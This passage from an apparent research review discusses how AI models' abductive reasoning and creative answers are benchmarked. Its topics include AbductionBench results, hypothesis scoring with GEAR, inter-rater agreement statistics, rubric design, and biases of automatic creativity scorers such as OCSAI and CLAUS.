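Guessing accounts for about a third of the gap on ART and half of it on e-CARE. The scoring probably accounts for some of the rest, because a model can evidently write a good explanation that differs from the reference. When Salimi and colleagues scored ART explanations by other methods in their survey, 94% of GPT-5.4's were valid, and a model judge preferred them to the human-written reference in 71.3% of direct comparisons. In the original e-CARE dataset, the writing task is to explain why a given cause has a given effect, while the choosing task is to find the cause. If AbductionBench kept that arrangement, the e-CARE comparison is also weak because its two scores come from different tasks.

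Medical diagnosis gives clearer evidence because each case has one disease as its answer. The survey used DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a supplied list, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to come up with three diseases itself. The supplied list both rules out most diseases and reminds the model of ones it might have overlooked.

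AbductionBench also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that picks from a set of options and returns probabilities but never generates text. Its maker, TypeSafe AI, has not disclosed how it works. Jev chose correctly on 86.7% of ART items and 88.0% of e-CARE items, about as well as many of the language models. These results also support the conclusion that a high score on short multiple-choice items is weak evidence that a system can come up with explanations. Jev differed more from the language models on long cases. It scored 36.0% on True Detective, while the best language model scored 73.3%.

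That 73.3% is well above the human average of 47% and the 42.9% that the best model in the survey had scored. But AbductionBench used only 50 of the stories, and they have been public since 2023, so a model may have seen some of the solutions.

Choosing also becomes harder when models aren't told how many options are right. Salimi and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tasks but let models pick more than one option. Accuracy fell for every model, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 27.7 for the smallest model. The task now requires judging whether each option is good enough to accept, rather than only ranking them, which is closer to the position of an investigator who suspects that none of the current theories is right.

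### When written reasoning helps

Asking for written reasoning greatly improved some scores and badly damaged others. Some of the largest changes that the AbductionBench team reports are these:

| Dataset and task | Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR: supply a missing fact in a logical argument | Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter: supply a missing fact given a set of rules | Gemma 4 E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
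| MedCaseReasoning: diagnose from a case report | Qwen 3.5 4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism: propose a mechanism in materials science | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| UNcommonsense: explain an unlikely outcome | Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| UniADILR-HGc: form a hypothesis under logical constraints | Gemma 4 E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

The gains came on problems where the solver has to link several pieces of evidence. Suppose anyone who is cold and wet catches a chill, and anyone with a chill stays at home. Tom is cold, and he has stayed at home. The missing fact is that he is wet, but finding it takes two steps backwards, from staying at home to the chill and from the chill to its two conditions. A model that writes "Tom probably has a chill" can use that sentence in its next step, while a model that answers at once has to make both inferences without writing down the first.

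Explaining an unlikely outcome involves no such chain. The first idea may be good, and each further step is another chance to replace it with a worse one, or at least with one that doesn't match the reference answer. The team's analysis of written reasoning fits this account. In wrong answers, the hypotheses varied more, and the model was considering the correct explanation in 16% of the steps, compared with 36% in right answers. That comparison is partly circular, since a model that never considers the right explanation will hardly ever give it. Good investigators also consider varied hypotheses, so a test with one reference answer may penalise models for doing the same.

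The evidence that written reasoning does harm is uneven. The most striking figure, the drop from 40.0% to 2.7%, comes from a dataset that software marked by exact match, so the model may have reasoned badly or may have put a reasonable answer in the wrong form. Salimi and colleagues present the result as a case of open-ended generation, although their inventory lists the dataset as constrained formal reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the same dataset rose slightly. UNcommonsense is better evidence because the effect was consistent. Written reasoning lowered the scores of seven models and left the eighth's unchanged.

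Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% of the time when it wrote eight. Harder items also lead the model to write more steps, so this doesn't show that it would have done better by stopping sooner.

### Evidence that arrives a little at a time

Investigators seldom get all their evidence at once, and they may have to drop an early suspicion when later evidence contradicts it. AbductionBench's one passive task imitates this with cyberattacks. The model reads 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about an attacker, usually four at a time, and names a suspected group after each batch.

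Models rarely corrected a wrong first answer. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and two went from right to wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, so models recovered in roughly 2% of those. The smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48% of episodes but never found the right group.

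Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. This is plausible, particularly as each model could see its own earlier answers and had little or no built-in reasoning available to reconsider them. But a model can't switch to the real culprit if it knows nothing about that group, whether it sees four clues or twenty. A model may also have good reason to settle early, because each case begins with the attacker's profile and motives, which may be the most informative clues. A fairer test of revision would start with misleading evidence and check that the model gives the right answer when it sees all the evidence together.

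Other work makes anchoring more credible. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans had models play Concept, a board game in which one player hints at a word and the others guess it. People succeed more than 90% of the time, but no model exceeded 40%. The models had trouble correcting their first hypotheses as more hints arrived, even though the words in the game are less obscure than the names of hacking groups. *Graph of States*, which proposes a system for abductive tasks, also lists failed backtracking and early stopping among the typical faults of existing systems. Even on static tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna explicitly corrected its own reasoning in one of 684 written answers.

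In the interactive tasks, the model has to gather the evidence as well as interpret it. It plays a doctor in four of the five tasks and looks for a fault in a cloud computing system in the fifth. The best score on any medical task was 58.0%. In the cloud task, where the model must name both the faulty component and the type of fault, the best score was 10.0% and four of the eight models scored zero. Each task had 50 episodes with one attempt at each, so chance could easily shift a score near 50% by about seven points.

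The model judge rated the opening question or action as relevant to the right answer in 35% of episodes. Those episodes ended in a correct diagnosis 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. The most likely reason is that a model that understands a case both asks better questions and diagnoses better, so training models to choose better first steps might not by itself improve their diagnoses.

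Questions also became less relevant as the episodes went on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52% to 25%. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because models stop asking once they solve a case, so the long episodes are mostly hard cases. The measure may also miss useful questions, because the judge knew the right answer and assessed whether each question bore on it. For example, a doctor might ask about recent travel to rule out malaria, but if the patient turns out to have pneumonia, the judge may count the question as irrelevant.

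### Several good answers and one reference

The objection to CreativityBench's single reference answers also applies to explanations, but more strongly for some items than for others. If a patient has pneumonia, a doctor who suggests bronchitis is wrong, however reasonable the suggestion was. A two-sentence story has no true account of what happened between the sentences, only what readers supply, so the reference answer is one writer's suggestion.

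Readers also fill gaps in the evidence with different assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues, in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023), criticise ART for relying on unstated assumptions. One of its stories is about a woman called Jenny, and the preferred hypothesis mentions "the house". If that isn't Jenny's house, the hypothesis explains nothing. The people who wrote and judged ART's hypotheses online each brought their own assumptions, so an equally sensible person may disagree with them about the best explanation. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, point out more generally that commonsense beliefs vary between people and that earlier methods wrongly treat them as universal. Two solvers can reason equally well and still disagree because they start with different values of P(h) in the formula.

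Even questions in formal logic can have several possible answers. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 supplied the missing fact in 99.6% of items from a dataset called AbductionRules but only 21.5% of items from ProofWriter. The researchers suspect that the gap is partly because several different facts could complete a ProofWriter argument, whereas AbductionRules has short, tightly constrained answers.

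Testers can relax the single-reference rule by accepting an answer if the reference is among the model's first three suggestions, as the survey did for diagnoses. They can also ask a judge which of two explanations is better, without assuming that the reference must win. The choice of method changes the ranking. On ART, GPT-4o came first when software measured how closely the models' sentences resembled the reference, but GPT-5.4 tied for first with a Llama model from 2024 when a judge compared the explanations.

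### Scoring a set of hypotheses without a reference

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, do away with the reference altogether. They treat a hypothesis as a small computer program that turns inputs into outputs. The model has to propose one hypothesis after another, each different from the last, and the software scores the whole set on three qualities:

- **Consistency:** the hypothesis reproduces every observation.
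- **Generalisability:** it makes definite predictions for many new inputs. A hypothesis that predicts more is easier to refute, so it earns more trust if it survives.
- **Diversity:** the hypotheses in the set make different predictions from one another.

Suppose a machine turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1, an example adapted from the paper. Four hypotheses fit, and their predictions for three new inputs are as follows:

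| Hypothesis | Input 0 | Input 2 | Input 12 | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reverses the digits | 0 | 2 | 21 | 3/3 |
| It always gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| It divides the number by itself | None | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| It has a list of the three cases seen so far | None | None | None | 0/3 |

All four are consistent, but the list is useless because it predicts nothing new. The other three can illustrate the two ways GEAR measures diversity.

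The first measure, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. Each input here gets two, so γ = 6/3 = 2. Adding a reworded version of "it always gives 1" would leave γ unchanged, but a method that compares wording might count it as a new idea.

The second measure, β, compares the hypotheses in pairs. Each pair's score is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct predictions that both hypotheses make. Reversal shares no predictions with either of the others, so both of its pairs score 1. "Always 1" and "divide by itself" share two of their three distinct predictions, so they score 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The average of the three scores is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.78.

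In Peirce's deductive stage, disagreements between hypotheses also show which experiment to run next. Feeding the machine a 2 would separate reversal from the other two hypotheses, and only a 0 would separate those two from each other.

He and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, on 1,500 problems with one to four observations each. They stopped each attempt after three bad hypotheses, meaning ones that didn't run, contradicted an observation or repeated an earlier idea. The models produced 50,340 hypotheses. Models with around 70 billion parameters were consistent only about 20% of the time, and larger models did not necessarily produce more diverse sets of hypotheses.

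Marking against reference answers would have rejected around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses, which is the most important figure for the objection about such answers. These hypotheses fitted everything the model had seen but disagreed with the reference on cases it hadn't seen. Many rules will fit four observations or fewer, so the share would probably be lower for a problem with more evidence.

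GEAR only works with hypotheses that a computer can run, so it can't score explanations about things like lorries and murderers. It also has no equivalent of P(h), so it doesn't penalise implausible hypotheses. The rule "always give 1, except that 12 becomes 57" is implausible, but it is consistent, makes a prediction for every input and adds to the diversity of the set. GEAR is therefore better at measuring the range of explanations a model can find than its ability to pick the best one. Still, He and colleagues found that training small models to raise their GEAR scores also improved their accuracy on ordinary abduction tests, so the scores don't just reward arbitrary exceptions.

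### Finding a rule that somebody has changed

Another way to avoid disputes about the right answer is to build it into the test. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes a framework called Elenchos, which starts with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a tiny language for computing with functions. It gives a model the original system and a copy whose rules may have changed. The model has to decide whether any rules differ and, if so, which ones. The task is like watching a chess game and working out that the players have agreed to move bishops like knights.

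Because the researchers made the changes themselves, they know the answer without relying on anyone's common sense. But the task is narrower. As AbductionBench points out, the model reports its diagnosis in terms of a fixed set of possible changes, so Elenchos is closer to choosing from a long list than to inventing an explanation.

Models often noticed that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the change. More time to reason helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary. Performance dropped substantially when several changes interacted, and models then often found only some of them.

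## How consistently people score open answers

Elenchos comes with an answer key, but nobody has a list of everything a fork could be used for, so people have to judge how good each suggestion is. Psychologists have scored such answers for decades, and their records show how often two careful readers agree.

### Trained raters and independent experts

Usually, at least two trained raters independently score each answer's originality from 1 to 5. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the three qualities raters look for. Uncommonness is how rarely the idea appears in the sample, remoteness is how far it is from what people usually think of, and cleverness is how smart, funny or insightful it is. An answer can have one without the others. Eating soup with a fork would be a rare suggestion, but it is close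 to a fork's normal use and isn't clever.

Research teams often check how well raters agree on a sample of answers first. In *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, for example, three trained raters independently scored 10% of the answers, and scored the rest only after the researchers had checked that they agreed well enough. If two scores for an answer are far apart, raters commonly review the answer and agree on a score together.

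The raters should not know who wrote an answer. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes an experiment in which students rated the creativity of collages by children and adults. Students who were told the artists' ages gave higher ratings than students who weren't, even when the researcher had swapped the ages. Knowing that a chatbot wrote an answer could plausibly affect its rating too.

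Teresa Amabile, a psychologist who developed the consensual assessment technique from the late 1970s, objected to training raters because their agreement might then only show that the training had worked. In her technique, the judges know the field but get no criteria or training and are not allowed to confer. Each judge rates the creativity of the products relative to one another, in a different random order. The judges also rate technical quality and sometimes beauty, so that the researcher can check whether their creativity ratings only reflect how well made a product is or how much they like it.

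Under this approach, a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Agreement therefore counts as validity by definition, so a unanimous panel cannot be wrong. Because answers are rated relative to each other, the ratings also make it hard to track AI progress. If one panel rates last year's answers and another rates this year's, both sets could average 3 even if the newer answers are much better.

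How much judges need to know depends on what they are judging. Hennessey and colleagues report that children and adults from many backgrounds rate paper collages reliably. But when Kaufman, Baer and colleagues compared 10 experts' ratings of 205 poems with those of 106 non-experts, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and did not match the experts.

### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters sort 100 uses for a fork into original and ordinary. Each calls 6 of them original, and they coincide on 2:

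| | Rater B: original | Rater B: ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: original** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Rater A: ordinary** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, so raw agreement is 92%. But two people who each picked 6 answers at random would agree nearly as often. Both would say "original" 0.4% of the time (0.06 × 0.06) and "ordinary" 88.4% of the time (0.94 × 0.94), which makes 88.7% after rounding. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

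κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater had called half of the answers original and they had still agreed on 92 of the 100, kappa would have been 0.84.

For scores from 1 to 5, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation instead. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Suppose one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The second rater always scores two points higher, so the version that measures consistency is 1, but the version that measures absolute agreement is only 0.33. Consistency is enough for deciding which of two models is more original if the same raters score both, but deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement.

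### When good answers are rare

In the fork example, a lazy rater who called every answer ordinary would agree with rater A 94% of the time, more often than rater B does. The lazy rater's kappa would be 0, which reveals the problem, but kappa is very unstable here because it depends on a handful of answers. If the two careful raters had both marked the same 3 answers as not ordinary, instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.47. With only 1 such answer, it would have been 0.11. A set of 100 answers is too small to show whether these raters share a standard.

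Real data are often just as lopsided. Sun, Gu and colleagues, in *A New Dataset and Method for Creativity Assessment*, collected 7,030 different uses for a bowl and a paperclip. Raters scored each from 0 (invalid) to 4, with 1 for a common use. The average score was exactly 1 for 4,167 answers and at least 3 for only 111, or 1.6%. One top-scoring answer was using a paperclip to hold your nose while swimming. At that rate, a researcher would need more than 3,000 answers to find 50 that score at least 3. Similarly, 94% of the human scores in Domanti and colleagues' data fell on one point of the scale.

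Scorers also tend to agree less on the answers that matter most. In *Engaging in Creativity Broadens Attentional Scope*, three trained coders had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for each person's average over all answers, but 0.68 for the two answers each person had picked as their best. Part of this drop is expected, because an average over two answers is less reliable than one over many. But anyone looking for a system's best idea has to rely on those less reliable scores.

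### Six judges and 1,245 answers

Before scoring originality, researchers have to throw out answers that are not really uses at all. Reports of studies often skip over this step or mention it in half a sentence. Kucwaj and Kroczek, in *ChatGPT as a Competent Enough Judge in Validating Responses*, asked six students to do it for 1,245 uses of a paperclip, a rubber band and a newspaper. All six worked from the same instructions. A valid use had to:

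- draw on the object's own properties
- be physically possible
- be clear and specific
- need little or no alteration to the object
- serve some practical purpose

The judges also saw seven to nine marked examples for each object. For the rubber band, a slingshot was valid, "weapon" was too vague, and replacing a broken fan belt was impossible because the band would snap.

Even so, the six judges were unanimous on only 58% of the answers. Unanimity among six people is a demanding standard, though. The judges accepted 83% of answers on average, and six people accepting at random at that rate would be unanimous about a third of the time. The 58% also implies that an average pair of judges agreed on between 75% and 86% of answers, compared with about 72% by chance, so the judges did share a standard, but only loosely.

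Some judges were consistently stricter than others. Of the 15 pairs of judges, 13 differed significantly in how often they accepted an answer, which random slips would not explain. The criteria allowed for such differences because "minimal" alteration has no obvious limit. One judge might accept a papier-mâché mask as a use for a newspaper, while another might object that the newspaper no longer exists. But consistent differences can also come from carelessness, because a judge who accepts every answer without checking it will look lenient.

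These verdicts affect every later score. A lenient judge accepts more answers, which raises the fluency score, and raters may then give a high originality score to an answer that a stricter judge would have rejected.

### What raises agreement

Averaging the scores of more raters improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel out. If raters' scores correlate at r on average, the reliability of the average of n raters is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Hennessey and colleagues recommend this formula and a minimum reliability of about 0.70. In Sun, Gu and colleagues' data, the correlations between raters ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 and averaged 0.47. At that average, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for three raters and 0.90 for ten.

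Published figures can therefore also make individual raters look more consistent than they are. *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment* (Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek, 2025) reanalysed 4,752 answers about three objects. The intraclass correlations for the average of three raters were 0.84 to 0.91, which corresponds to about 0.64 to 0.77 for one rater. When the researchers simulated using two raters per answer instead of three, the reliability of people's overall scores fell by about 0.05. One rater was much more reluctant than the others to give a 5, but correcting for such differences barely changed the scores (the corrected and original scores correlated above 0.99). The researchers think this is because the raters agreed well on which answers were better, and they warn that the correction may matter more where agreement is lower.

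Extra raters can't make up for too few questions. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018), three untrained people scored participants' uses for a brick and a knife. The scale described each point in words, from a "very obvious/ordinary use" at 1 to a "very imaginative/re-contextualized use" at 5. Some raters scored more harshly than others, which accounted for 27% of the variation in scores, but they ranked participants in nearly the same order. The reliability of the rankings was 0.65. By the paper's figures, even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to about 0.71, because participants who did well with the brick often did less well with the knife. Using four objects with the same three raters would raise it to about 0.80.

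The reliability was only 0.47 for judging people against a fixed pass mark, where raters' severity matters. The study also didn't test raters without the written descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped. Detailed rules can also fail. In *Toward Universal Creativity Assessment by Untrained Judges*, 41 judges scored 100 ideas on four criteria, and the scores on the criterion defined by four clear rules were too unreliable to use.

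Examples seem to bring raters' scores closer to those of experts. In *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed five psychologists 16 sample drawings before asking them to rate a new set. The psychologists' average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of five artists, but they might have agreed with the artists fairly well without the samples.

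Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?* describes an experiment that included an untrained group. Its members agreed with one another as much as the trained judges and the experts did, but their ratings didn't match the experts'. The trained judges were also more consistent when they rated the same pictures again four weeks later. So training didn't make judges agree more with one another, but it may mainly have changed which ratings they agreed on. This is evidence against the idea that agreement guarantees validity.

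The best-controlled evidence favours comparing answers in pairs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in two ways. They scored each painting from 1 to 5, and they also looked at pairs and said which painting was better. The experts and the paintings were the same both times, so the method was the main difference:

| Measure (1 is perfect) | Scores from 1 to 5 | Pairs |
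|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' rankings | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Match between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.757 | 0.836 |

Judges who compare two items don't have to decide what a 4 means. Comparing also takes more work, since the experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores. Comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Some of that advantage must come from the coarseness of the scores, because rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale produces many ties. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 judging sessions, mostly from education, and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

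Picking the best and worst item from a small group can take even less work. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports that this method matched the reliability of ordinary ratings with about 30% as many judgements. But participants were judging how positive or negative words were, and people probably share a clearer standard for that than for originality.

A serious drawback of comparisons is that one answer always wins, even if every answer is useless. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by taking paintings whose scores from 1 to 5 the experts had agreed on, and placing the other paintings relative to them. A tester could do the same with a few well-understood answers about forks.

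### Marking the wet-street question

To match a rubric, the wet-street question has to be more specific: "A street is wet on one side and dry on the other. Give up to three explanations, say which is most likely, and say what you would check." A short rubric could give up to two points for each part:

| Points | Explanations | Favourite | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None accounts for the dry side as well as the wet one | Would hardly ever happen | None, or one that could not change the favourite |
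| 1 | One or two different causes account for both | Happens occasionally | The result would count for or against the favourite |
| 2 | Three different causes account for both | Common on an ordinary street | The result would favour one named explanation over another |

An answer with 0 for its explanations gets no further points. Without that rule, "it rained" would earn two points for being common. Here are three invented answers:

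1. "It rained in the night. Check the weather report."
2. "It rained and then the sun dried one side, or a cleaning lorry came past, or a water main is leaking. Most likely the sun. See whether the wet part matches the shadow of the houses."
3. "A film crew hosed one side down to make it shine on camera, or people were washing their cars, or somebody was watering the front gardens. Most likely the film crew. Look for cables and cones along the kerb."

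| Answer | Explanations | Favourite | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, both raters | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2, both raters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, rater A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, rater B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Both raters read the third answer carefully, but rater A thinks it gives one cause three times, since in each case somebody sprayed water on that side of the street. Rater B counts three causes because different people were doing different things. Rater A has also never seen a film crew hose down a street, while rater B lives near a studio and sees it every few months, so they start with different values of P(h), the probability of the explanation before considering the evidence.

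Whoever writes the rubric could settle both points by defining a cause as a source of water and saying that the street is quiet and in a small town. The raters would then agree on 3. But someone else could reasonably define causes the other way, and the same answer would get a higher mark.

### Carelessness and competing standards

Suppose rater A had missed the leaking water main in the second answer and given it 1 for its explanations. Rater A would correct the mark once rater B pointed out the leak. They would still disagree about the third answer after discussing it, because neither has overlooked anything. If they compromised on 4, the final scores would show an agreement that didn't exist, so researchers should report how well raters agreed before any discussion.

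Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that disagreement about taste is information rather than error. They collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 creative professionals on AI-made adverts, web pages, apps and videos. The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the instructions than on how attractive it was. One reviewer praised the image in an advert as "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

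Low agreement may reflect different tastes, but tired or confused raters would disagree too. One way to tell is to repeat some answers in a later batch. A rater who gives the film crew 0 both times is applying a standard, while one who gives it 0 and then 2 is probably guessing. Written reasons can also show that two raters are answering different questions. Sun, Gu and colleagues suspect that cultural differences caused some of the disagreement among their raters, who came from countries including the UK, India and China, but they did not test this.

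A narrower standard can remove much of the disagreement. *The Effect of Brief Stair-Climbing on Divergent and Convergent Thinking* counts a use as original only if no other participant gave one of the same kind. After training, the study's main coder reached a kappa of 0.81 with an earlier coder. However, this rule ignores how good an idea is, so a silly use can count as original when a brilliant one that two people thought of does not.

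Averaging scores from more raters reduces the effect of careless marking but doesn't establish which standard is right. If four out of five raters share rater A's view of what counts as a different cause, the film-crew answer will get a low average, and a panel with the opposite majority will give it a higher one. Testers can avoid some of this problem by reporting separate marks for range, likelihood and checking, so readers can see where the raters differed.

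## How well machines score open answers

Human raters cost money, get tired and disagree with one another, so researchers have tried using software to score open answers. A program can score thousands of suggested uses for a fork without fatigue, but it can also apply the wrong standard to all of them.

### The distance between an object and its use

One of the first automatic scoring methods is based on the assumption that original ideas connect distant concepts. Software calculates the semantic distance between the object and the answer as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their arrows. Researchers use the same formula to compare two respondents' answers.

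In an example from Domanti and colleagues, the object is a shovel and the answer is "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between the two is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. Digging a hole would presumably have a smaller angle and get a lower score.

The formula does not check whether an answer is a use for the object. By the same kind of measure, "coffee" and "drink" are 0.46 apart, while "coffee" and "write" are 0.93 apart. Someone listing uses for coffee would therefore score about twice as much for "write" as for "drink", whether they meant using coffee as ink or just typed the first verb that came to mind. Nonsense can score very well because unrelated words are usually far apart, and a clever use can score badly if its description contains words that often appear near the object's name. For example, bending a fork into a hook for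 spoons might score badly because "fork" and "spoons" often appear together.

Sun, Gu and colleagues tested the method on their data on uses for a bowl and a paperclip. Distances calculated from older language data, which gives each word one fixed vector, correlated at only 0.065 with human ratings. Distances from newer models that process the whole phrase correlated at 0.293, which leaves more than 90% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Nonsensical answers can't be the main reason for the weak correlations, because the researchers had already removed answers that a rater considered invalid.

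Studies that average each person's scores across all their answers find stronger correlations, because errors on single answers partly cancel out. Semantic distance may therefore be good enough to compare groups of people, but it is a poor way to find the best idea in a list.

### Scorers that learn from human ratings

Another approach is to train a language model to predict the scores people gave to a large set of answers. In 2023 Sun, Gu and colleagues did this for a simple version of the task, deciding whether or not an answer was creative. When judging uses for a bowl, their model was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for always giving the more common verdict. ChatGPT, without this training, was right only 65% of the time because it called too many ordinary answers creative.

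The training carried over to other objects. A model trained only on paperclip answers correctly judged 72% of the uses for a box, even though those uses came from a different study with different raters. Always choosing the more common verdict would have been correct 58% of the time.

Researchers now have two ready-made scorers of this kind, OCSAI and CLAUS. According to Domanti and colleagues, OCSAI is a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 answers from nine datasets. Its scores have correlated with people's at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. CLAUS was trained on far more answers, 136,621 in 12 languages, but it isn't clearly better. When Saretzki and colleagues tested OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4 on answers written by people, OCSAI matched human ratings best, followed by GPT-4 and then CLAUS.

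A trained scorer reproduces the standards of the people whose ratings it was trained on. If they gave high marks to using a fork to knight hamsters, the scorer will too, and it will have learned little about whether a use would work. It may also be unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, people tend to describe a use for a fork in a few words, while a chatbot may write a full sentence with instructions.

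### 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork

Domanti and colleagues tested scoring on answers from both people and a model. They used a collection in which 81 Italian psychology students had three minutes per object to say aloud as many original uses as they could for a shoe and a fork. GPT-4o answered the same questions in 81 separate chats. It gave 3,548 valid answers, almost 44 per chat, and the students gave 1,265, almost 16 each.

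Two trained raters had scored all 4,813 answers without knowing where they came from. The researchers then had three machines score the same answers. OCSAI and CLAUS worked in their usual way, and GPT-4o got the instructions that the human raters had followed. For each scorer, the researchers split the students at the median of that scorer's marks into a more creative half and a less creative half. One student in the more creative half suggested laying a fork across an anthill as a bridge for the ants, while one in the less creative half suggested painting with a fork.

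The human raters put the more creative students first, GPT-4o second and the less creative students last. All three machines put GPT-4o first:

| Scorer | GPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |

The human averages are close together because 94% of the human scores were exactly 2.0. The raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.93, so they must have picked out nearly the same few exceptions. Only 19 answers scored 4 or more, and students wrote 13 of them, although they supplied only about a quarter of all the answers.

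The machines used the scale differently. OCSAI gave 60% of answers a 3, CLAUS's scores fell in a narrow band a little above 3, and GPT-4o's scores varied widely. An average of 3 would be excellent from these human raters but mediocre from OCSAI, so a pass mark set for one scorer can't be used for another.

Including GPT-4o's answers also made OCSAI look much less accurate. The correlation between its average scores and the human ones was 0.59 for the students' answers alone and fell to 0.28 for all the answers. Checking OCSAI only on people's answers would not have revealed this drop.

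### Extra detail and extra marks

A machine might give GPT-4o's answers higher marks because it favours text written by machines. Researchers call this self-preference, though the term fits loosely here because neither OCSAI nor CLAUS wrote any of the answers. Or it might give the same idea more marks when the answer includes more detail. One chatbot answer for a shoe reads "Portable Zen Garden" and then explains how to fill the shoe with sand, add pebbles and make a rake from toothpicks, whereas a person might have written only the first three words.

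To separate the two explanations, Domanti and colleagues cut every answer down to its core idea, such as the portable Zen garden, and had the machines score everything again:

| Scorer, core ideas only | GPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

Every scorer now rated the more creative students highest, although OCSAI's difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The average score GPT-4o gave its own answers fell by 1.43 points. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the machines' preference for machine-written answers disappears once elaboration is controlled for.

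Arora and colleagues had trimmed answers in the same way in 2025, but OCSAI still rated the core ideas of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than people's. Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from how they grouped the people. Arora and colleagues compared the models with one undivided group. Domanti and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the half of the students that each scorer had rated highest, which favored the students.

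Taking the midpoint of the two student groups gives a rough average for all the students:

| Scorer | GPT-4o's lead, full answers | GPT-4o's lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

In this comparison, trimming removed the preference in CLAUS and reversed it in GPT-4o, but about two thirds of it remained in OCSAI, the scorer that Arora and colleagues used. So detail explains most of the machines' preference, and OCSAI may have a further bias.

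Trimming answers to three words removes detail and leaves little of a model's typical phrasing, so the experiment can't show whether the machines had favoured the length of the answers or their style. Tang and colleagues left the phrasing unchanged. They found that OCSAI gave higher scores to people who worked with ChatGPT than to people who worked with another person, and that adjusting statistically for the number of characters in each answer significantly reduced this advantage.

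The human raters didn't score the trimmed answers, so they may have favoured detail too. Some credit for detail is reasonable, because the sand and toothpicks show that the Zen garden could be built, and a test of resourcefulness should reward that.

### Models that agree with one another

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, is more favourable to model judges. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash write 300 uses for five objects, including a fork and a cotton swab. A third of the answers were common uses and a third were creative ones. For the last third, the researchers gave the models detailed advice and then pressed them four times to do better.

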